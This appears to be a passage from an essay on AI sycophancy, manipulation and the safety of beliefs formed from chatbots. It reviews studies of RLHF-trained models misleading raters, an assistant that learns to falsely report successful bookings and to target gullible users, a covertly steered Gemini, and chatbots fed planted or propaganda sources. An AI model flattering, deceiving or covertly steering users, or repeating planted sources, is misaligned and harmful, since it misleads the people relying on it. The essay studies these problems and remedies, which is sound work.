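The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, without letting it move too far from the original. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. If base(y) is the original probability of an answer y, and r(y) is its reward, the new probability is proportional to

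base(y) × e^(β × r(y))

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree or correct her. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × g), where g is the extra reward for agreeing. In an invented example, the original chatbot agrees 20% of the time, g is 1 and β is 2. Training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to about 1.8, so the trained chatbot agrees 65% of the time. If people had preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to about 3%. Rewarding approval has little effect where the original chatbot was already confident of the truth. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward for agreeing would have raised this only to 0.7%.

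When training optimises strongly for reward, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest, even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every setup they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that their analysis doesn't imply that RLHF always makes models more sycophantic, because the direction of the effect depends on bias in the comparisons. If raters recognise the right answer and prefer it, the same training makes a chatbot more accurate.

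### More convincing, but no more correct

Raters can't always recognise the right answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks on which errors are hard to spot. In one, a small Llama model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. The researchers trained the models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

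Training led people to approve 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers but barely changed the share that were correct. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
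| Reading, from people's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures are uptake rates. The models were wrong about as often as before, so the training caused harm by making their errors more persuasive. After the first reward was used in training, readers misjudged 58.5% of all the answers they saw, which is worse than chance.

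The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, quoted passages selectively and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model's programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the judges wrote. The judges made at least as much effort with the trained models, since the readers still used their full three minutes and the programmers spent slightly longer on the code. But three minutes is too short to read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, so readers with more time might have caught more errors. The models were also far weaker than today's.

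Wen and colleagues also changed the incentive directly by rewarding models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy then improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, had taught the models to be convincing when they were wrong.

### Learning which users to mislead

A developer can also train a chatbot on its own users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with a small Llama model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other models to play the users. In one setting, a booking service, the booking tool returned an error that the customer couldn't see, and customers tended to give bad ratings when the assistant reported it. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through.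 Sometimes it asked for more details as if there had been no error, or tried to talk the customer out of the trip.

This experiment shows what a system says when its claim is false, which a rerun with a new random seed does not. If a real customer used the trained assistant and her booking succeeded, her belief that she had a ticket would be true, but it would be unsafe if the tool could easily have failed. The original model almost always behaved properly in this setting, so the difference came from the reward.

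In another setting, simulated users discussed personal problems, such as the temptation to take drugs. Only users whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot gave it good ratings for encouraging them. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to identify and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

If a chatbot did the same with factual claims, its average advocacy rate would be a poor measure of the risk to any one person. Suppose 2% of users were gullible, and the chatbot argued for a false claim with all of them and nobody else. Its average rate would be 2%, but the rate for gullible users would be 100%. Other users would be protected only as long as they could not easily have seemed gullible. Someone who normally sounds independent might sound gullible after a bad week.

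Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. Mixing in conventional safety data did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer customers away from booking instead. Customers would find that harder to detect, since it needn't involve any false statements.

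Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they admit that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. Their results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

Later work used rewards closer to those of a business. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, while instructing them to stay truthful. For one Qwen model, the share of social media posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%. For a Llama model, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, and disinformation in social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Most of the other harmful behaviours measured also became more common. But the rates of false claims stayed low, so a commercial reward doesn't automatically produce a system like the sponsored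 pharmacy chatbot, which always gave the same answer.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

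The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please people at the expense of the truth should do well in a trial that measures how pleased they are.

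The episode is weaker evidence about false beliefs. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. It published no figures on how often the model endorsed false claims, and many of the bad replies concerned feelings and decisions.

### A hidden goal, with and without manipulation

A company or campaign may want a chatbot to win people over to a particular choice, whether or not they enjoy the conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro such a goal through its instructions. The Google DeepMind study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They considered a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds or a choice between two invented health supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to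 three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal of promoting one side, and its instructions told it to use specific manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative techniques. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Flip cards:** participants didn't talk to an AI. They turned over cards with fixed arguments, which also favoured one side.

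Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. In the table, "switched" is the share of people who began on the opposite side and crossed over. "Strengthened" is the share of those who were neutral or already agreed and who moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement.

| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
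| Public policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On public policy, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, both versions also led more people to switch than the cards did, again without differing significantly from each other, though explicit steering strengthened more people's existing preferences. In health, explicit steering led more people to switch than the non-explicit version or the cards did, while the non-explicit version strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. People found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The cards were unusually effective there, perhaps because they took the form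 of reviews by other users.

Some people also acted on their new opinions. Both versions made participants more willing to sign a petition about the policy and to stake bonus money on their chosen investments, but neither had a significant effect on donations to a campaign or spending on the supplements.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet the two versions persuaded about equally well. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. These percentages are rough because the AI judge that identified the techniques agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples. Still, forbidding deception and leaving out manipulative techniques don't seem to protect people much from a one-sided conversation.

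The study shows that many people's preferences depended on which side they happened to hear. It can't show how much of the effect came from the hidden goal, because no group talked to a chatbot without one. It also can't show what share of people were misled, because there was no settled truth for the model to depart from. The funds and supplements didn't exist, and the policies were controversial.

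### Gorin's politician

On the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, Gemini may have been manipulating people even when it used none of the listed techniques. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk says that someone manipulates you if he tries to make you do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals any reasons you have for it. The manipulator doesn't have to hide anything. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024), Klenk calls this the indifference view and extends it to systems that may have no intentions. Influence is manipulative if it serves some goal and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why that method was used. For example, a video site may recommend the next clip because it will keep someone watching, whether or not she has any reason to watch it.

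Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, illustrates the view with the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks good arguments are the most effective way to win the election. Klenk counts her as manipulative, even though her arguments may be sound. A chatbot trained on approval can be manipulative in the same way. If it gives good reasons only because raters rewarded them, it manipulates its users even when it tells them the truth.

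Klenk's verdict depends on why the politician chose her arguments, while the safety condition depends on what voters would have come to believe if her claim had been false. The two often agree, because a politician who cares only about votes will usually use bad arguments when they work better. Klenk even suggests a counterfactual test for AI systems, which compares a system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. But this test changes only the system's aim, and a test of safety has to change the facts.

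They disagree if the voters are hard to fool. Suppose the politician tells a town that its bridge needs repair and shows the voters the engineer's report. The voters check every claim and always punish errors, and they could not easily have been less careful. If the bridge had been sound, she would have told them so, because a false alarm would have lost her the election. Their belief about the bridge is safe, and so is anything else they might have learned from her. Yet on Klenk's view she has manipulated them, since she showed them the report only to win votes.

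A belief can also be unsafe without manipulation. The man who read noon off the stopped clock and told his friend the time was trying to give his friend a good reason for the belief, but the belief was unsafe.

Klenk's view may count too much influence as manipulation. He gives dressing up for a job interview as an example of influence that isn't rational persuasion, coercion or manipulation. But most candidates choose a suit because it makes a good impression, not because it reveals reasons to hire them, so they seem to be manipulators on his view. He accepts a similar result for parents who steer young children without explaining why, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. He also admits that he has yet to specify what revealing reasons involves, and that his view might imply that all generative AI is manipulative.

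OpenAI rewards its models for correct and helpful answers as well as for ones that users like, so a reply may have several explanations. Klenk holds that an action either is manipulative or isn't, a view that is hard to apply when approval explains only part of the action. The safety condition avoids this problem because we can apply it without deciding why the chatbot gave its answer.

But safety misses that the politician's honesty depends entirely on the voters' vigilance, and that she would exploit them if they became careless. If that could not easily happen, the safety condition gives the same result for her as for someone who cares about the truth. Many people would still object to her attitude, and they would have a practical reason to worry if she moved to another town.

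Manipulation also doesn't require an unsafe belief. Klenk discusses a case of Anne Barnhill's in which Janice plans a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. If her parents would have worried, and could not easily have felt otherwise, her belief about them is true and safe, but her father has still manipulated her by making her feel guilty. A defender of the safety condition can accept this, because the condition is not meant to cover every way of treating people badly.

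### When a different incentive is near

A chatbot might also have had different incentives. How easily that could have happened depends on what else would have had to happen for the change to reach the user.

A sponsor can influence a chatbot quickly if the operator only has to add a line to its instructions. If the sponsor and the operator have already agreed terms, the sponsored version is a close possibility even before anyone makes the change. If the chatbot already learns from sales, nobody needs to add an instruction, because the sponsor's interest is already part of its actual policy.

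Changing the reward signal takes longer, because the developer has to train and test the model again. But such changes can be frequent. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. Changes to the reward are also harder for users to see. If a hospital publishes its chatbot's instructions, patients still can't see what the model was rewarded for in training, so a change of reward could alter the advice while the published text stayed the same.

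A new reward is an especially close possibility during a small trial. While OpenAI was testing the April update on some users, others who got the old version could easily have been in the test group, much as Tom could easily have picked a different thermometer from the box. Someone who asked ChatGPT a question a month after OpenAI withdrew the update was in a better position, because by then OpenAI had restored the old version and was adding tests for sycophancy.

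Even an incentive that the developer could very easily have adopted may make little difference. Suppose a user could equally easily have got a model from before or after training on a new reward. With El and Zou's Llama model, the average rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches would be 2.4%, compared with 2.3% for the original model alone. With the first reading model in Wen and colleagues' table, the chance that a reader accepts a wrong answer would rise from 41% for the original model alone to 53%. Someone judging the risk therefore needs to know both how the new reward would change the model and how easily the developer might have adopted it.

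A change of owner is usually more remote. A sale can take months, and the model stays the same until the new owner retrains it or changes its instructions. A person who asks about her roof on the day of the sale is using the same system as the day before, and someone running a downloaded copy may not be affected. The risk is greater for people who use the same service for years, because they may still trust it based on a record it earned under different incentives.

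## An honest system that others can mislead

A chatbot can mislead people even if nobody has changed its instructions or its rewards. Suppose a father asks one whether a child's car seat passed its crash test. The chatbot searches the web, finds a page with the testing agency's name on it, and tells him the seat passed. If the page had reported a failure, the chatbot would have told him that instead. But it can't tell the agency's pages from good imitations, and the company selling the seat could easily have published an imitation.

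This chatbot is honest in that it asserts only what it takes to be true, but other people can manipulate what it takes to be true. As before, we judge what it takes to be true by how it behaves.

A system is honest when it asserts what it takes to be true. Safety also depends on whether what it takes to be true would have been different if the facts had been different. Honesty and safety can therefore each occur without the other, as four versions of the car seat chatbot show.

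| | The father's belief is safe | The father's belief is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest system** | The chatbot reads the result from the agency's own register, which nobody else can edit | The chatbot reads the result from web pages that the seller could easily have forged |
| **Dishonest system** | A sales chatbot calls every seat safe, but a separate program blocks the answer unless the register agrees | The same sales chatbot works without the separate program |

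The creationist teacher and the consistent liar are human examples of dishonest speakers who can still give people safe beliefs. The honest chatbot that relies on forgeable pages is harder to detect than the sales chatbot, because it would pass any test of whether it says what it believes.

### Truthful posts, unsupported conclusions

A manipulator may not need to forge anything. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models feeds of social media posts about six real events, including the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings crash. Each post agreed with the record of the event, but the researchers paltered with the models by choosing and arranging the posts to suggest a particular rumour without stating it.

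The researchers first asked each model what the feed showed and how confident it was. They then named the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. They repeated this five times for each of 1,090 rumours. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. The average acceptance rate was 74.4% for commercial models and 70.3% for openly available ones.

The models supplied the missing step themselves. In one feed, some posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet outside the Charlie Hebdo offices near the start of the attack, and later ones reported his death. A model concluded with 0.92 confidence that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. In another feed, about the Sydney café siege, a model turned a count of 13 people into 13 hostages.

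The dataset labelled the rumours either false or unverified, so some of them may be true. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often models accept claims that the posts don't establish, which isn't quite the same as how often they accept falsehoods. A model that accepts a true rumour on the basis of these posts is right only by luck. Most of the models were old or small, and none is among today's leading systems.

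The researchers also used the same procedure to produce feeds for 80 true claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automated classifier rated how strongly the feeds promoted their claims at 0.89 for the true claims and 0.90 for a set of 158 rumours. How strongly a feed promoted a claim therefore gave almost no indication of whether the claim was true. However, 38.8% of the feeds for true claims contained a post that would establish the claim by itself, compared with 6.3% of the feeds for rumours.

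Asking several models did little to correct the errors. A majority vote of five runs accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that reviewed the feed and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The voters and the reviewer had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. Someone who learned that five analysts had reached the same conclusion might reasonably, but wrongly, take it as confirmation.

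The conclusions also didn't usually depend on a single post. In a separate test with six models, removing the most influential post from a feed reversed the model's acceptance in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when the researchers removed another post at random. A moderator who found and deleted the most influential post would often leave the false impression in place.

Hu and colleagues compare these errors with an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026. A Claude agent in a cybersecurity exercise came across a real company and concluded that it was part of the exercise, because its name resembled the fictional target's and the exercise network gave access to the company's systems. So a model can make this kind of mistake without anyone trying to mislead it, and a manipulator only has to make it more likely.

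### A sanctioned source in five chatbots

Manipulators outside the laboratory have already reached commercial models. *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine of the British think tank Demos, uses one case to show how hostile states can manipulate what AI systems retrieve and present to users. The source in that case was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation that presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it.

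*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test in which researchers took 50 claims from ten of the Foundation's articles and asked models from five companies about them in English, French and German. All five models cited the Foundation favourably at least once. The models' answers served the operation's purpose in 16.6% of cases, either by endorsing its claims or by treating its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing what kind of source the material came from, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

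One of the claims was that people close to President Zelensky were mining cryptocurrency and so draining Ukraine's power grid. The error can be followed from one party to the next:

1. The Foundation published the claim as the result of an investigation lasting months. Other sites carried its material, and the models cited it through 437 different links. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes this as one source made to look like many.
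2. Mistral Small 3.2, a model from the French company Mistral, came across the article and took the Foundation for a real human rights group.
3. The model then told the person asking that there was a link between the state of the energy system and the activities of senior officials, and cited the investigation as support.
4. A user who trusted the answer would have come to believe the claim. By then the Foundation would have been just a name in a citation, and the user would have been relying on the model's judgement of it.

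Only the first party has any reason to think the claim is false. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the study didn't include the last step and provides no uptake rate. The 16.6% includes answers that treated a claim as open to debate without arguing for it, so it isn't purely a rate of advocacy.

The companies also questioned how well the study represents their products. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model studied, GPT-4.1 Mini, and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant, which has built-in reasoning. These are fair points about how common the problem is among ordinary users, but the case still shows that a model can promote Russia's interests without ever having been told to.

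### Who deceives whom?

It is tempting to say that the chatbot deceived its user, but it doesn't meet the usual definition for AI systems. Ward and colleagues' definition, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* sets it out, has three conditions. One agent, S, deceives another, T, about a claim if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action,
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false, and
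3. S does not believe that the claim is true.

Intention, like belief, can be tested through behaviour. S causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is its reason for acting as it does, so that another policy would have been just as good for S if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

Suppose the car seat had failed its crash test, and the seller had forged a page saying that it passed. The father would have believed something false, but the chatbot would have taken it to be true, so the third condition fails and the chatbot deceives nobody. The definition is meant to exclude hallucinations, bugs and anything else that a system treats as true. But the seller meets all three conditions. He published the page to sell the seat, he knew what it said was false, and he wouldn't have published it if the father had been certain to buy the seat anyway. He has deceived the father through the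 chatbot, and he has deceived the chatbot too, if it can have beliefs.

In the actual case the seat passed, so the father's belief is true and the second condition fails as well. Nobody, including the seller, has deceived him. His belief may still be unsafe, because safety depends on what he could easily have come to believe, whereas the definition of deception concerns what he actually believes.

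A small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows the same gap. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice then decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats, so a weak signaller gets 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending. It therefore always defends, and the opponent always believes that it is strong.

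A weak signaller deceives the opponent. If the signaller is strong, the opponent's belief is true, so the definition does not count this as deception, even though a weak signaller would have produced the same belief. Like the customers of the sponsored pharmacy chatbot, the opponent is right 90% of the time, just as often as if it had ignored the signal.

Sahbane and colleagues then trained a signaller with a check that tests a policy against the three conditions in every possible situation and rejects any policy that deceives. The signaller learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak, which makes the opponent's belief safe. This works because the signaller observes its own strength, and in Ward and colleagues' framework an agent is never wrong about what it observes directly. A chatbot doesn't observe crash tests, so it can be wrong about their results. If someone could tamper with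 the instrument that measures the signaller's strength, the signaller would honestly signal a strength it didn't have, and its policy would still pass the check.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that hard cases such as wilful ignorance disappear for algorithms, because the developer decides what an algorithm treats as true. This argument fits hand-written programs but fits language models badly, since no developer goes through a model's beliefs one at a time. A developer might know that its chatbot trusts forged pages and not fix this because checking sources costs money. The chatbot would still be honest, though the developer might not be, and the father's belief would be equally unsafe whatever the developer's motives.

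### Fake barns

Now suppose the seat passed and nobody forged anything. Is the father's true belief unsafe because a seller could have forged a page?

Philosophers have argued about a related question since 1976, when Alvin Goldman published a case he credited to Carl Ginet. A man driving through the countryside sees a real barn and believes it is one. He happens to be right, but he doesn't know the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look just like barns from the road.

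Pritchard calls this environmental luck. The stopped clock's owner is right despite a fault in the clock, whereas nothing is wrong with the driver's eyes, the light or the barn, and only his surroundings make a mistake easy. Goldman was inclined to deny that the driver knows he is looking at a barn, and Pritchard denies it too. Sosa thinks the driver does know, at least in a basic sense, because he is right thanks to his eyesight. Sosa compares this to an archer's shot, which can hit the target through skill even if a gust of wind could easily have spoiled it. In 2005, Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne varied the details of the case, including where the fakes stood, and found that their verdicts shifted in ways that were hard to explain. In a 2014 survey by David Colaço and colleagues, people tended to say that the driver knows.

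If the web already contains forged crash test reports and the chatbot's search happens to return a genuine one, the father is in the driver's position. Even someone who thinks the driver knows should agree that the father could easily have been wrong. The case of the seller who held back is harder to classify because there are no fakes anywhere. He is more like the lottery winner who would have poisoned the glass of water if she had lost. Neta and Rohrbaugh say the drinker knew what was in that glass.

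There is a good argument that the restrained seller doesn't matter. The agency tested the seat and published the result on a page that the chatbot read correctly. If an unused ability to interfere were enough to spoil the father's belief, hardly anyone could learn anything from a letter or a phone call, since someone could nearly always have forged the letter or imitated the voice. A hostile state could also destroy what people know about a subject just by preparing to lie about it.

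The opposing argument is that a belief can be unsafe even when nothing goes wrong, just as money in an unlocked vault is unsafe even on nights when nobody steals it. The father would have asked the chatbot in the same way if the page had been a forgery, and nothing available to him would have been different. He was lucky that the page was real, as Tom was lucky to have picked a thermometer that worked.

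The second argument seems stronger as an argument about safety, and the first as an argument about knowledge. One can accept that the father's belief is unsafe and still hold, with Sosa, that he knows the seat passed. The worry about letters and phone calls then has less force, because it becomes a reason to say that most forgeries are remote possibilities. A forgery is a nearby possibility only if someone who is able to forge a letter could also easily have decided to do so.

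Whether the father's belief is safe also depends on what the restrained manipulator would have done. A rival company might have planted a false report that the seat failed. That report would have given the father a different, false belief, so it makes his actual belief unsafe only on the wider test. The seller didn't need to forge a page because the seat passed, but he would have forged one if it had failed. In the nearby situations where the seat is dangerous, the father still believes that it passed, so his actual belief fails even the narrow test, although no false statement about the seat has appeared.

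Nozick's grandmother did not have this problem because she could see for herself that her grandson was well. The father's situation is more like that of Phil, who had only Jill's word about the orca.

### How near is the manipulator?

Let m be the share of nearby situations with a false claim in which somebody plants support for it, and let a be the rate at which the system accepts what they plant. If the system would otherwise get the facts right, then

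share of hearers misled = m × a × uptake rate

Suppose, using invented figures, that the seat would have passed in 90 of 100 nearby situations, the chatbot accepts 70% of forgeries, and the father believes whatever it tells him. If the seller would have forged a page in half of the situations where the seat failed, the father is misled in 35% of all the situations where it failed, and the graded safety of his belief is 96.3%. If the seller would have forged a page in 1% of those situations, the father is misled in 0.7% of them, and graded safety is 99.9%.

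Cost affects m, and the cost can be low. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, Chinese shopping sites openly sell tools for getting content into AI answers, at roughly $520 to $4,765 for three months. One provider, which said it had served more than 200 clients, guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. A seller's guarantee is poor evidence that the product works. But if the product does work, a company could pay for it out of an ordinary advertising budget, and little else would have to change for the company's content to reach the father.

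Even cheap manipulation is a remote possibility if nobody has a motive for it. Anyone could pay to spread a false boiling point for a solvent, but almost nobody would gain from it. When someone has a strong motive, manipulation may be a close possibility even if it is expensive. If the seller had written the forged page and a lawyer talked him out of publishing it the evening before, the forgery was a close possibility, however rare such sellers are.

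Targeting matters because it concentrates the danger on particular questions and dates. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia appeared, accusing the US Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's falsehoods. A Texan who asked these tools about Talarico that week and got an accurate answer could easily have got a false one, but the risk for somebody asking about train times had not increased.

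Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat propaganda, and much of the disagreement may come from the questions they ask the models. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, even when the questions came from its own propaganda, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about the war. When models gave the Kremlin's view, they cast doubt on it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies exaggerated the problem by relying on too few questions.

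A much higher figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The nonprofit tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream news outlets hardly cover. On contested matters, each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Sometimes the models did so "in their own voice", with no context or rebuttal.

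Both results can be right. Thousands of reliable articles discuss the war in Ukraine, so a planted page is one source among many. On an obscure topic, it may be the only page. "Contested" also covers some claims that nobody has shown to be false, so the 70% probably overstates how often the models misled anyone. Still, a person who asks about a well-known battle is probably much safer than one who asks about a small town that only a propaganda site has written about, even if both get true answers from the same chatbot. A crash test of an unpopular car seat is likely to have as little coverage as the small town.

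### What would protect the father

Training a chatbot to be more honest wouldn't change how often people plant falsehoods, and it needn't change how often the chatbot accepts them. It would stop the sales chatbot from calling every seat safe, which is worth doing. But a perfectly honest chatbot would still pass on the seller's forgery in good faith. Honesty in a fuller sense, which includes saying how well supported a claim is, could help a little. If the chatbot had told the father that it had found just one page and hadn't confirmed who wrote it, he would have had a reason to check.

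The chatbot's good faith also makes it harder to say who is at fault. The seller is most to blame for a forgery he publishes, and a firm that knowingly gets it into AI answers shares the blame. The developer decides how the chatbot judges its sources and can test how easily a fake gets through. The operator decides whether it searches the whole web or only a register. The father controls very little, and he can't be expected to recognise a forgery that got past the system he consulted. Miller and colleagues address their recommendations to governments, AI companies and civil society, which seems right because none of them controls the whole channel.

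One remedy is to check sources. The Global Disinformation Index suggests a regularly updated exclusion list of sites that belong to known hostile states. This should help with an operation like the Foundation, which governments had already identified. But the list wouldn't include a page that a car seat company put up last week. Limiting the chatbot to the agency's register would stop that forgery too, but the chatbot couldn't answer questions about anything not in the register.

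Another remedy is to check whether the sources support the conclusion. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether each post would establish the claim by itself. If a feed strongly promotes a claim but no post establishes it, the monitor warns the model, which can then answer "uncertain". The monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and only 4.4% of feeds that presented ordinary posts from the same events in chronological order. With the monitor, four small models became more accurate at deciding which claims to accept, by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original feeds and 5.6 to 13.7 points on feeds with fictional names.

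The improvement is less impressive given that 158 of the 238 claims in the test were rumours, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, and each scored lower on the original feeds. Some of the gain may therefore come from general caution, especially since the models could answer "uncertain" only when they had the monitor. The monitor also has trouble with true conclusions that require combining several posts, because it looks for a single post that settles the claim. It wouldn't catch the seller's forgery either, since a page stating that the seat passed supports the claim directly.

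Independent correction can protect the father where these checks fail, as Frank protected Sonny from a mistake about the milk, but it has to rest on different evidence. Five analysts who have read the same feed can't replace one who was at the scene, and a second chatbot that searches the same web may find the same forged page. Before he fits the seat, the father could phone the testing agency on a number he didn't get from the chatbot. The seller's forgery couldn't affect the agency's answer.
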